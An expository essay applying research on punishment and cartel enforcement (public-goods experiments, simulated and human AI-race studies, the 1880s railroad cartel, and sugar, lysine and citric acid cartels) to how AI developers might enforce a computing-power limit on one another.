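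The students knew how many periods there were, so the earlier argument about a known last period predicts that selfish students would never punish or contribute. The students did something very different:

| Average contribution, out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment | Last period, without | Last period, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New groups each period | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

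Contributions rose as soon as the experimenters introduced punishment and fell as soon as they removed it, so the threat worked before anyone had carried it out. Students also did punish low contributors. In the fixed groups, a student who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received an average of 6.8 penalty points and lost about two-thirds of that period's earnings.

In the game without punishment, students could respond to a free rider only by contributing less, which also hurt the members who had cooperated. Grim trigger puts B and C in a similar position. Fehr and Gächter argue that targeted penalties let a minority of members who are willing to punish keep the selfish ones contributing. The comparison isn't a fair test of grim trigger because the game without punishment had a known end.

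The students who punished strangers were very unlikely to meet them again, so they had little reason to expect a profit from it. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger at free riders. Managers get angry too, but a company usually takes weeks to decide on a costly action against a rival, and it involves lawyers and directors. However, companies that face the same few rivals for years have a material reason to punish that these students lacked.

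### Penalties aimed at cooperators

When any player can punish any other, players who kept to the agreement can be punished too. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran a similar game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Groups stayed together for ten periods with punishment and ten without, and each token a student spent on punishment took three from the target. The students did not learn who had punished them.

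Students punished low contributors in every city, and the severity differed only slightly between cities. "Antisocial" punishment, in which students punished someone who had contributed at least as much as they had, varied greatly. It was rarest in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham and most common in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh. In some cities, students punished generous members as harshly as free riders.

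Average contributions ranged from 29 percent of the endowment in the least cooperative city to 90 percent in the most cooperative when participants could punish each other, and from about 25 to 58 percent when they could not. In some cities, antisocial punishment (the punishment of cooperators) cancelled the whole benefit of being able to punish. Low contributors who had been punished gave significantly more in the next period in only 11 of the 16 cities, and this response was weakest where antisocial punishment was most common.

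Revenge explains part of the antisocial punishment. Students who were penalized in one period spent more on antisocial punishment in the next. They could not identify their punishers, but high contributors were the most likely suspects. Antisocial punishment was also more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms against things like tax evasion. These are correlations across 16 groups of students, so they are weak evidence about which industries or companies would behave this way.

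AI developers have a motive for punishing cooperators that the students lacked, because slowing a rival may win them customers or the lead. The students gained nothing by taking tokens from a generous member. If developers B and C can penalize developer A for exceeding a limit on computing power, they may be tempted to conclude that A exceeded it even if it didn't. A would also know who had penalized it, which makes revenge easier.

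### A simulated race with a prize

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) studied punishment in a simulated race between AI developers. They used evolutionary game theory to see which strategy spreads through a population. Players meet in pairs and, rather than calculating carefully, tend to copy whoever earns more.

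In each round of a race, a player either follows safety precautions and advances one step, or ignores them and advances s steps, where s is greater than 1. The first to finish takes a large prize, and players who finish together split it. A winner that ignored safety throughout then suffers a disaster with probability p_r and loses everything, but the disaster does not harm the other players.

Suppose a race takes 100 steps, the prize is 10,000 and s is 1.5. Two safe players finish in 100 rounds and split the prize, so each earns 50 per round. Two unsafe players finish in two-thirds of the time and would each earn 75 per round if no disaster followed. An unsafe player that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, worth 150 per round before the risk of disaster. With a disaster probability of 0.6, and ignoring small payments during the race, the row player's average earnings per round are:

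| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 50 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | 60 | 30 |

This is again a prisoner's dilemma. The general conditions come from comparing the same payoffs. Mutual safety pays more than mutual risk when 1 > (1 − p_r)s, or

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

Safe play spreads only if it also earns more on average against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. Measured in units of the prize per round when both are safe, a safe player gets 1/2 from a safe rival and nothing from an unsafe one. An unsafe player gets (1 − p_r)s from a safe rival and half that from an unsafe one. Safety therefore spreads when 1/2 > (1 − p_r)(3s/2), or

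p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

For s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, both players are better off taking the risk, and above 0.78, safe play spreads without help. Between the two thresholds, players would do better if everyone were safe, but unsafe play spreads. Between about 0.67 and 0.78, a player who was sure of meeting a safe rival would choose safety, but unsafe play still spreads because a safe player who meets an unsafe one gets nothing.

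Han and colleagues added a strategy that starts safe and then copies the rival's last move, which often sustains cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. It made no difference in this race, because a rival that is unsafe from the start gains a lead in the first round and keeps it until it collects the prize. The results also stayed the same when unsafe players had some chance in each round of being fined that round's income, because the final prize was so much larger.

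### A sanction that slows both players

Han and colleagues introduced players who always act safely but slow down any rival that was unsafe in the previous round. Their real-world examples of this punishment include reporting misconduct to the authorities or the press and refusing to collaborate. Punishing also slows the punisher, which represents the time and effort it takes.

Suppose first that the sanction slows both players by the same amount x. If x is smaller than s, the unsafe player still wins, but it needs longer to collect the same prize. Its earnings against a punisher fall from (1 − p_r)s to (1 − p_r)(s − x). In a long race, punishers do better than unsafe players against an even mix of the two when approximately

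p_r > 1 − 1/(3s − 2x).

With s = 1.5, a stronger sanction extends safe play further down the band:

| Speed that each player loses | Disaster probability above which punishers beat unsafe players |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 |
| 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 or more | 0.33 |

In the last row, neither player ever finishes. The punisher was going to lose the race anyway, so it gives up very little by stopping. A sanction can therefore work even when it slows the punisher as much as the target. In the public-goods games, by contrast, punishers gave up little compared with the harm they inflicted. For real developers, the result depends on how much the losing firm would otherwise have earned. Second place in AI can be worth a great deal, and a firm with large revenues from it would lose much more by halting its own work.

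Punishment also does not last on its own. When everyone is safe, punishers have nobody to punish, so they earn as much as safe players who would never punish. The population can drift toward these non-punishers, after which unsafe players return and exploit them. In the simulation, safe players, unsafe players and punishers replace one another in a cycle.

A sanction that slows the target much more than the punisher can suppress development that is worth its risk, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Suppose a safe player's punishment slows it by 0.3 and its unsafe rival by 1.0. The safe player then moves at 0.7 and the rival at 0.5, so the safe player overtakes the rival and wins the prize. Punishers now beat unsafe players at any probability of disaster, including those below 0.33, where the risk is worth taking. At a probability of 0.1, two unsafe players each earn 67.5 per round,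 compared with 50 each for two safe players.

Here, "worth its risk" is measured only by the players' earnings. If a disaster also harmed the public or the rival, mutual safety would become preferable at a lower probability of disaster, and some of what is classed as over-regulation in the model would be sensible caution. In the example, the punisher wins the race because it punishes, so it would also gain from imposing the same sanction on a safe rival. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a firm might interfere with a competitor for selfish reasons, such as by cyberattack, but in their simulation only safe players can punish, and they can punish only unsafe ones.

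They also tried rewards, in which a safe player gives up some speed to help another safe player go faster. Rewards did not suppress worthwhile risk-taking, but within the dilemma band they generally reduced unsafe play less than punishment did. Players who accepted help without giving any also always did better than those who gave it.

### Punishing only broken promises

Over-regulation is hard to avoid if nobody knows the disaster probability in advance. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) changed the simulation so that players can first promise each other to be safe. The agreement takes effect only if both players accept it, and a player risks a sanction only for breaking it, so one that openly refuses can take risks without penalty.

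The successful strategy in much of the dilemma band was to offer a promise, keep it if the rival also promised, punish the rival if it cheated, and play unsafe against anyone who refused. With the earlier payoffs and a disaster probability of 0.6, two such players earn 50 each. Against a rival that refuses, each side earns 30, so refusing brings no advantage. At a probability of 0.1, two players who refuse earn 67.5 each, more than the 50 from a safety agreement, so refusal spreads. The players thus end up with the choice that suits the level of risk without a regulator telling them what it is.

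Cheaters promise to play safe and then play unsafe. If punishment reduces the punisher's speed by 0.3 and the cheater's by 1.0, the cheater loses the race. If it reduces both speeds by 1.0, the cheater still wins, but slowly, and some cheaters survive by exploiting players who make promises but do not punish. An outside institution that slows cheaters without any loss to the other players produces results similar to those of punishment by the players themselves.

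The simulation behind that last result leaves out much of what a neutral enforcer is for, so it does not show that rivals can do without one. Every player sees at once whether its rival kept its promise, and nobody can make a false accusation. Each promise is also between only two players. A developer cannot keep a promise to B to develop safely while racing against C, because it has only one development program. If one of several developers refused to make the promise, restraint could therefore end among all of them, unless the others were willing to hold back while it raced.

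### People and language models in the same race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested a version of this race with real people. Its main analysis covers 338 participants, recruited online, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company and, after every round, saw the rival's choice and both companies' progress. An unsafe choice advanced a company by 1.5 steps and a safe choice by one. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

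The winner received 100 points but could lose all its earnings. The probability of this was the share of rounds in which it had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. Two players who are always safe split the prize and earn 1 point per round, so each can expect 50 + 9 = 59 points. Two who are always unsafe can each expect 50 + 18 = 68 points, multiplied by the probability of keeping them. Safe pairs therefore earn more once the maximum risk exceeds 1 − 59/68, which is the 13 percent threshold mentioned earlier. Players who are always unsafe can expect about 61 points when the maximum risk is 10 percent, 27 when it is 60 percent and 7 when it is 90 percent.

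Participants nevertheless chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had predicted that people would choose unsafe development less often at 90 percent than at 60, and that a participant's general taste for risk would affect their choices, but neither prediction held.

Part of the explanation may be that a small breach brings a large gain. Against a rival who is always safe, one unsafe choice in a nine-round race is enough to win by half a step. When the maximum risk is 60 percent, that choice exposes the winner to a risk of only about 7 percent and raises its expected earnings from 59 points to 103.

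The finding in the title, that players who were behind took more risks, came from a later, exploratory analysis and is fairly weak. When both players had just chosen safety, each step of lead went with about 26 percent lower odds of an unsafe choice. This estimate was statistically significant in only one version of the analysis, and the pattern changed when the player had just made an unsafe choice itself. The link with the rival's behavior looked stronger, as the odds of an unsafe choice were more than twice as high after the rival had made one. But when the researchers allowed for some pairs being more prone to unsafe play in general, the comparable link was less than half as strong and no longer clearly different from zero.

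Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for one of Google's Gemini models, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent. The human average was 56 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came close, at 54 percent, but no model reproduced the variety of human play.

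The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, but it predicted almost nothing about GPT-5-nano's next move. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in nearly every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest, which is what maximizes the pair's joint earnings in those two treatments. But it was playing a copy of itself, which is an unusually predictable rival, so this is weak evidence of how it would play against others.

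Pham and colleagues found good reasons to be cautious about using language models to test how companies would respond to an agreement. Telling a model that its company's executive was cautious or bold changed its share of unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points. In a separate check, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. The check did not cover the stronger models, which may follow the game much better.

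### What players could do to a rival

Neither of the 2026 experiments tested joint punishment, because the players had no separate sanction:

| Study | Who played | Possible response to a rival that cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Gächter | Students | Pay to reduce its earnings, or contribute less |
| Herrmann and colleagues | Students in 16 cities | Pay to reduce its earnings, or contribute less |
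| Han and colleagues, peer sanctions | Simulated players | Slow it down at some cost in speed |
| Han and colleagues, commitments | Simulated players | Slow it down if it broke a promise |
| *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* | People recruited online | Turn unsafe |
| Pham and colleagues | Language models | Turn unsafe |

Turning unsafe in the race experiment is a poor measure of willingness to punish. It takes 0.4 points per round from an unsafe rival, but also earns the player an extra 1.4 points and keeps the player from falling further behind. A participant might do it out of anger or to catch up, and the choices alone don't show which. In the public-goods games, by contrast, students always had to give up some of their own earnings to punish.

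The stakes were small in all of these experiments. The prize in the race experiment was worth £2, and Fehr and Gächter's students earned about $34 for two hours. An AI company would risk far more by punishing a rival, but it might also gain far more from deterring one, so it is unclear which way larger stakes would shift the results. The student experiments are better evidence about which options change behavior than about how often companies would use them. They make it plausible that a penalty aimed at one member keeps a group cooperating better than general retaliation does, and that some people will misuse it.

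The simulations resemble companies less than the experiments do. In them, strategies spread over many races as a population of 100 players copies whoever succeeds, whereas the handful of AI developers are in a single race and have no earlier winners to copy. The thresholds of 0.33 and 0.78 follow from the assumed payoffs and are not estimates of how dangerous AI must be before firms cooperate. The four AI race studies are also not independent confirmation of one another, because Han co-wrote all of them and they use closely related payoffs.

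In all four studies, players also see an unsafe choice right after it happens, and a disaster harms only the developer that caused it. Real developers may hide a breach for months, and the disaster they fear could harm everyone. A more direct test would let people in a race pay to slow a particular rival, based on evidence that arrives late and is sometimes wrong.

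## The Chicago railroad cartel and its price wars, 1880 to 1886

In the 1880s, the railroads that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast had to decide whether to punish one another on late and ambiguous evidence. Their cartel, the Joint Executive Committee, set an official freight rate and allotted each railroad a share of the traffic. It began with three members (the New York Central, the Pennsylvania, and the Baltimore and Ohio) and later had as many as five. No federal law forbade such agreements until 1887, but courts generally refused to enforce contracts in restraint of trade, so only the other railroads could punish one that broke the agreement.

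Each railroad had a strong motive to cheat. Laying track was very expensive, but carrying one more carload cost little, so extra traffic was profitable even at a discount. To discourage cheating, the members hired a cartel consultant, Albert Fink. According to the economist Glenn Ellison, Fink announced the rate each week and paid people to count the cars leaving Chicago. Every car had its owner's name painted on the side, so Fink knew how much each railroad carried. But he did not know what shippers really paid, because a railroad could officially charge 30 cents per 100 pounds and secretly offer a large shipper less.

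The railroads responded to suspected cheating with a general price war. At the start of the first one, the official rate fell from about 35 cents to 16 in a week. In other weeks it went as low as 12.5 cents, and the railroads were probably losing money at that rate. After some weeks or months, the rate jumped back up.

The cartel's members also sought outside advice on rates. According to the *Report upon Differential Rates*, four railroads chose the members of the Advisory Commission on Differential Rates in January 1882 to advise on how much rates to different Atlantic ports should differ. The railroads still had to punish cheating on their own.

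### Telling cheating from bad luck

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, argued that the main difficulty for a cartel is finding out about secret price cuts. Once rivals discover a discount, they match it, and it stops being worth offering. Rivals will soon catch a firm that gives discounts to many customers. If they have a 1 percent chance of hearing about any one discount, they have a 63 percent chance of hearing about at least one of 100. Cheating is therefore safest with a few large customers. Rumors are unreliable because buyers invent offers to get a better price, and a firm caught cheating may blame a disobedient employee.

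Without direct proof, a firm has to infer cheating from lost business. In one version of Stigler's model, it suspects a rival when the number of regular customers it loses and the number of them that the rival gains are both more than one standard deviation above average. Stigler put the chance of this happening by luck at about 10 percent, although a normal distribution would make it nearer 3 percent. Even at 3 percent, a firm that checked weekly would suspect an innocent rival more than once a year.

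A cheat can exploit this uncertainty by staying just below the level that arouses suspicion. Suppose there are three sellers, and customers return to their usual seller 95 percent of the time. With 20 customers in the market, a cheat can stay below that level while taking extra sales worth about 11 percent of its normal business from each rival, compared with only about 2 percent when there are 400 customers. AI developers would be closer to the 20-customer case if their agreement covered large training runs, since each firm does only a few a year.

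More observations make the evidence clearer, but collecting them takes time. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares detecting cheating to a dice game in which a player expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 and loses 20. A fair die would produce a result at least that bad about 8 percent of the time. If the player loses 400 rounds out of 1,000, luck is no longer a plausible explanation, but by then the cheating has gone on for 1,000 rounds. Noisy evidence therefore delays detection even when rivals see every result immediately.

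Stigler thought the best protection against secret price cuts was to inspect each firm's output and make firms that exceeded their quotas compensate the others. The Joint Executive Committee had quotas and car counts but still had price wars. If the Pennsylvania carried far more grain than usual one week, it might have offered secret discounts, or more shippers might have wanted to send grain to Philadelphia.

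### Price wars when nobody has cheated

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modeled how a cartel could survive this uncertainty. Each firm chooses its output and sees the market price, but not how much the others produce. A low price may mean that someone has produced too much or that demand has fallen. The firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all compete normally for a fixed number of periods and then go back to restricting output.

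Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) point out that Stigler described the reverse situation, with hidden prices and visible quantities. The railroads were closer to Stigler's case, but they also had to interpret an ambiguous signal.

The worked example of developers A, B and C shows why the punishment should be temporary. Each still earns 3 per period under the limit and 1 when all race, and a lone cheat earns 5. Suppose that an innocent period looks suspicious with probability q and a period of cheating looks suspicious with probability r. After a suspicious period, all three race for N periods and then return to the limit. Compared with racing forever, the agreement is worth an extra

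X = 2/(1 − δ + δq(1 − δᴺ)).

Cheating for one period gains A 2 and raises the chance of punishment by r − q. Punishment costs A the fraction 1 − δᴺ of X, starting one period later. A therefore keeps to the limit when δ(r − q)(1 − δᴺ)X is at least 2, which simplifies to

(r − 2q)(1 − δᴺ) ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

With a discount factor of 0.95 and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in each period:

| Chance that cheating looks suspicious | Shortest punishment that deters it | Share of time spent racing | Value of the agreement, as a steady payoff per period |
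|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 periods | 13% | 2.76 |
| 30% | 6 periods | 23% | 2.60 |
| 20% | 15 periods | 43% | 2.32 |
| 15% | None is long enough | | |

In the first three rows, nobody cheats, so every punishment is a mistake. Grim trigger would also deter cheating in the first row, but a false alarm would end the agreement after 20 periods on average, reducing its value to 2.03. A punishment shorter than three periods would waste less but make cheating worthwhile.

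In Green and Porter's model, firms know that nobody has cheated, because they understand one another's incentives, but they still respond to low prices with a price war. If they ignored low prices, each would have a reason to cheat in the next period. Once a price war starts, no firm gains by holding back alone, although renegotiation remains a problem because the firms would all gain by agreeing to end the war early.

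The firms can reduce the waste of price wars by demanding less restraint from one another. A slightly lower cartel price costs them little profit but makes cheating less tempting, so they need fewer or shorter wars. AI developers could similarly choose a looser limit than the one they would want if they could monitor one another perfectly.

Green and Porter also assume that firms cannot single out a suspect. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin showed in 1994 that firms can often avoid wasteful price wars by moving market share from apparent cheats to the other firms. This requires evidence about who cheated, and the railroads' car counts could provide at least some of it.

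Temporary punishment suits freight rates better than AI development. Railroads can raise their rates again after a price war. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, however, firms may not return to restraint even after a fairly short race, so a race started by a false alarm could do lasting damage.

### What the weekly records show

Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, tested whether the railroads switched between cooperation and price wars. He used 328 weeks of records, from January 1880 to April 1886, which included total grain shipments, the official rate, newspaper reports of price wars and the weeks when the Great Lakes were open to ships. Ships carried grain more cheaply than the railroads, so Porter used the opening and closing of the lakes to separate changes in demand from changes in the railroads' behavior.

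Because the newspapers could be wrong, Porter also used rates and shipments to estimate in which weeks the railroads cooperated. Lee and Porter (1984), in *Switching Regression Models with Imperfect Sample Separation Information*, developed a related method for combining such estimates with unreliable reports. They too found that the railroads sometimes reverted to competition.

After allowing for costs and the volume of grain, Porter's preferred estimates put rates about 72 percent higher in cooperative weeks than in price wars. Official rates averaged about 28 cents in cooperative weeks and 16 cents in price wars. His model explained 86 percent of the variation in rates, compared with 32 percent when he relied on the newspapers. Some of that improvement was inevitable, because low rates themselves counted as evidence of a price war in the model. But Porter also rejected the simpler explanation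 that changes in cost and demand alone had moved the rates.

Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, give yearly counts of stable weeks by both measures. The remaining weeks were price wars:

| Year | Weeks in the data | Price-war weeks, newspaper reports | Price-war weeks, Porter's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| 1881 | 52 | 37 | 26 |
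| 1882 | 52 | 4 | 11 |
| 1883 | 52 | 5 | 0 |
| 1884 | 52 | 30 | 19 |
| 1885 | 52 | 40 | 26 |
| 1886 | 16 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 328 | 125 | 82 |

Cooperation therefore broke down in 25 percent of weeks by Porter's method and 38 percent by the newspapers' account. Neither figure shows why, because a cartel that collapsed from cheating and later formed again would also alternate between high and low rates.

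In *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, Ellison (1994) tested what happened before price wars began in order to distinguish the explanations. He first let the chance of cooperation each week depend on whether the railroads had cooperated the week before. His estimates imply that each week, cooperation had a 2.7 percent chance of turning into a price war, and a price war had a 6.9 percent chance of ending. On average, cooperation would last about 38 weeks and a price war about 14. He also found that rates in cooperative periods were close to what a single monopolist would have charged.

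Price wars were somewhat more likely after one railroad had won an unusually large share of the traffic or total demand had changed unexpectedly, but both effects were only marginally significant. In his 2022 lecture slides, *Dynamic Competition*, Ellison links price wars to unexpectedly low demand, but in the lecture itself he linked them to unexpectedly high demand. Low demand would match Green and Porter's model, while high demand would make more sense for railroads that could see traffic but not discounts.

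The threat of a price war, as Ellison measured it, was too weak to deter cheating. He roughly estimated that a railroad that cheated might gain 10 percent in market share while raising the chance of a price war by only a few percentage points. Fink may have been too slow to punish cheating, or he may have used better evidence than the surviving records contain, in which case the real threat was stronger. Ellison had only 8 to 11 price wars to study, too few to determine which explanation is right.

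He also found some signs of cheating. In certain periods, the railroads carried more grain than the official rate would explain, as they would if some were giving secret discounts. This evidence is only suggestive, but it counts against the idea that every price war was a mistake.

Mariuzzo and Walsh provide the best evidence that some price wars punished railroads that had not cheated. They compared expected New York grain prices with actual prices and found that surprises in that market, but not unusual market shares, set off periods of instability. No railroad controlled the New York grain price, so the railroads may have punished one another for events outside their control. But a price surprise could also have made cheating more profitable, so this evidence does not prove that the railroads were innocent.

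### When cheating is most tempting

Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, offered a different explanation for low prices. When demand is unusually high, a firm can gain more by undercutting its rivals, while the punishment comes later, when demand may be back to normal. The cartel prevents cheating by lowering its own price during the boom, so rates fall even though no firm is being punished.

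Suppose A, B and C have a discount factor of 0.6 and would respond to any visible breach with grim trigger. Breaking the limit normally gains A 2, but A then loses 2 in every later period, a loss worth 3 today, so A complies. Suppose a new generation of chips then doubles all the payoffs for one period only. Cheating now gains A 4, while the later losses are still worth 3, so A would break the limit. The firms could save the agreement by loosening the limit until cheating gains no more than 3. This remedy is awkward for a pacing agreement because it permits faster development just when progress is already fastest.

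Rotemberg and Saloner thought their theory fitted the railroads, but Ellison found little evidence of lower markups or more frequent price wars at the times it predicted. His results gave some support to Green and Porter instead. Evidence from other industries is mixed. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, which uses data on US manufacturing, provides little support for price wars in either booms or recessions. In industries with high margins, though, margins tended to fall in booms and rise in recessions, as Rotemberg and Saloner predicted.

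The Great Lakes are a better test of whether firms compare present gains with future ones, because the railroads knew roughly when the ice would melt and ships would take some of their business. Lobato and Walsh, in *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, showed that a cartel expecting a large and lasting fall in demand cannot keep charging the rate that maximizes joint profit, because its members have too little future business to lose. Mariuzzo and Walsh found lower markups when demand was about to fall and higher ones when it was about to grow. They also note that grain buyers could bargain harder when the lakes were about to open, which would lower rates even if no railroad was tempted to cheat. On this evidence, unexpected shocks explain the start of price wars better than booms do, while expected changes in demand may explain some of the movement in rates between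 wars.

Debt may also have made the railroads less willing to wait for future profits. *The JEC Revisited* contrasts their cartel with one among express companies, which had lent more than they had borrowed. The express cartel had no breakdowns in the same period. A comparison of two cartels is not enough to show that debt made the difference, but the explanation fits the theory because debt can lower a firm's discount factor.

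## Sugar, lysine and vitamin cartels that preferred compensation to retaliation

The railroads responded to suspected cheating by all cutting their rates. Some later cartels found responses that lost them less money. The Sugar Institute, a trade association that most American cane-sugar refiners formed at the end of 1927, began by finding out whether anyone had cheated.

The Institute required each refiner to announce its price and terms openly and to sell to every customer on those terms, but it did not fix prices or output. Refiners could no longer give secret rebates or quantity discounts, and other rules covered freight, storage and brokers. A refiner could still announce a lower price, but its rivals would see it immediately and could match it.

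*Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (Genesove and Mullin, 2001) draws on detailed notes of the Sugar Institute's weekly meetings. Members used the meetings to interpret the rules, explain actions that might look like cheating, and investigate whether accused members had cheated. When members did cheat, the others retaliated only to a limited extent, which standard theory does not predict. Genesove and Mullin attributed this partly to the refiners' contracts with their selling agents.

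In the earlier example with false alarms, when cheating had a 30 percent chance of looking suspicious, A, B and C had to race for six periods after every alarm, and the agreement was worth 2.60 per period. If a hearing halved the false alarms without missing more real breaches, five periods would be enough and the agreement would be worth 2.81 per period. A slow hearing would reduce this benefit, because the accused firm could keep cheating while the hearing went on.

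Standard terms also help members recognize cheating that does not look like a price cut. Harrington (2006), in *How Do Cartels Operate?*, describes a graphite electrode cartel whose members charged 10 percent more for 28-inch electrodes than for the standard 24-inch size, and 40 percent more for 30-inch ones. One member, Showa Denko, introduced a 28.75-inch electrode at the 28-inch price. The market leaders told it to charge the 30-inch price or stop selling the product, and it stopped. A limit on computing power for new AI models would invite similar disputes, for example over whether further training of an existing model counted.

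The Sugar Institute's arrangement ended in 1936, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the refiners could not bind one another to keep to their announced prices.

### Quotas, scorecards and year-end purchases

The cartels that Harrington studied had to hide from the authorities. He used about 20 European Commission decisions from 2000 to 2004, mostly about cartels of the 1980s and 1990s. Most of these cartels divided the market as well as fixing prices, and many put more effort into monitoring sales than prices.

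In late 1992 the producers of lysine, an animal feed additive, agreed on a price but could not agree on how much each would sell. The price rose to 98 cents a pound, then fell to 68 cents by March 1993. They agreed on quotas later that year, and the cartel then worked well. Quotas helped because a firm that is sure of its share has less reason to win customers with discounts. An executive of Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), the American member, told the others that if ADM was assured of selling 67,000 tons by the end of the year, it would keep to the agreed prices, and he did not care what price they charged.

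Each of the five lysine producers sent its sales figures every month to an executive at Ajinomoto, the largest producer, who prepared a scorecard for the cartel's quarterly meetings. Members of the citric acid cartel also reported their sales, by the seventh of each month, to an executive at Hoffmann-La Roche, who phoned the figures back to them. Swiss accountants audited the reports.

A citric acid producer that exceeded its quota for the year had to buy product from those that had fallen short. Frequent reports usually made this unnecessary, because a firm that was ahead could slow its sales before the year ended. But in November 1991, Haarmann & Reimer was so far above its quota that it had to buy 7,000 tons from ADM, and it was reluctant to pay. The cartel's chairman, from Hoffmann-La Roche, warned that refusal would destroy the trust the cartel depended on, and told the two firms to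 find a solution. Haarmann & Reimer eventually bought the 7,000 tons.

Other cartels used different forms of compensation. The 1926 steel agreement in the last row comes from Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*:

| Cartel | What happened when a member oversold |
|---|---|
| Citric acid, lysine | It had to buy product from members that had undersold |
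| Vitamins A and E | It had to slow its sales, then buy product to cover any large excess left at year-end |
| Organic peroxides | A member that had undersold could demand purchases that covered its lost profit |
| Sodium gluconate | Its quota fell the following year |
| Zinc phosphate | A member that had undersold could receive a large shared customer for a time |
| International steel, 1926 | Its country paid $4 per excess ton into a fund, which paid $2 per missing ton to countries below quota |

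AI developers could copy some of these penalties. If A exceeded its limit on computing power, it could accept a lower limit the next quarter or pay B and C. But a lower limit would not remove the capabilities A had gained, whereas a cartel could largely reverse a breach by moving sales from one member to another.

Lysine producers threatened retaliation as well as demanding compensation. When Sewon, a Korean producer, demanded that its quota rise from 37,000 to 50,000 tons, ADM threatened to push the US price down to $1.30 a kilogram, against Sewon's target of $2.20, and to raise its own sales in Korea from 1,000 to 5,000 tons. Ajinomoto threatened an anti-dumping complaint unless Sewon limited its sales in Europe, and Sewon gave in. These measures would have hurt Sewon more than a general price war like the railroads', because they targeted its home market and its sales abroad.

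Harrington suggests that such threats made compensation work. Returning excess sales is hardly a punishment by itself, so oversellers may have paid because they feared a price war. It is unclear from the documents how important that fear was. The cartel in sorbates, a family of food preservatives, had a system of compulsory purchases among its Japanese members but abandoned it after 1981 and kept operating into the 1990s, so something other than compensation must have kept at least that cartel together.

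### Why members reported their sales

A firm that has oversold can avoid paying compensation by reporting less than it sold. Cheil, the smallest producer in the lysine cartel, later said that it had consistently understated its sales, and Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors.

Harrington and Skrzypacz built a model in which firms prefer to report their sales truthfully. Each firm sets its price secretly and knows only its own sales. Total demand varies at random but does not depend on price. After each period, every firm reports its sales and pays a fixed amount for each unit reported. The other firms split that payment equally.

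Suppose three firms each spend $5 to make a unit and normally compete at a price of $9, $4 above cost. The payment is $2 per unit. A firm that takes one sale from a rival pays $2 and loses the $1 it would have received from the rival's payment, so the extra sale costs it $8 instead of $5. The firms therefore compete as if their cost were $8. Each adds the same $4 and charges $12, and none has a reason to undercut that price secretly.

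The payments also have the same effect as year-end purchases. If the firms sell 33, 30 and 27 units, the first pays $66 and receives $57, while the third pays $54 and receives $63. The second pays and receives the same amount.

However, each firm can save $2 by leaving one unit out of its report. Harrington and Skrzypacz solve this by making the cartel more likely to collapse when total reported sales are low. Suppose total demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 80 to 100. The higher price earns each firm about $90 more per period than competition would. With a discount factor of 0.99, the cartel's survival is then worth about $7,000 to each firm. A firm reports honestly if each missing unit raises the chance of collapse by about 0.03 percentage points, because the expected loss then matches the $2 saved. A firm also gains nothing by overreporting, because it would have to make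 a larger payment, and a reported total above 100, which demand can never reach, could also end the cartel.

Even if every firm is honest, total sales average 10 units below the maximum, so the cartel has about a 0.3 percent chance of collapsing in each period. As in Green and Porter's model of price wars, the firms must sometimes carry out the threat when nobody has cheated. This becomes too costly if demand is unpredictable. If the firms' price is a fixed amount above cost and demand is equally likely to take any value in its range, three firms can sustain the cartel only if the highest possible demand is less than three times the lowest. For five firms, as in the lysine cartel, the limit is about 1.67 times the lowest.

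Real cartels resembled this model in their use of quotas, reports and payments, but there is little evidence that they agreed on when to stop colluding. Even the 1926 steel contract did not specify what would happen if a country refused to pay its fine. Harrington and Skrzypacz assume that members understood the danger of collapse without discussing it.

It is also hard to know how honest the reports were. In January 1995, the lysine producers were pleased to find only a small difference between their quotas and reported sales, but a firm can lie to make its reported sales match its quota. The evidence from the carbonless paper cartel is better, because the European Commission compared the figures the firms exchanged with their real sales and found the figures accurate.

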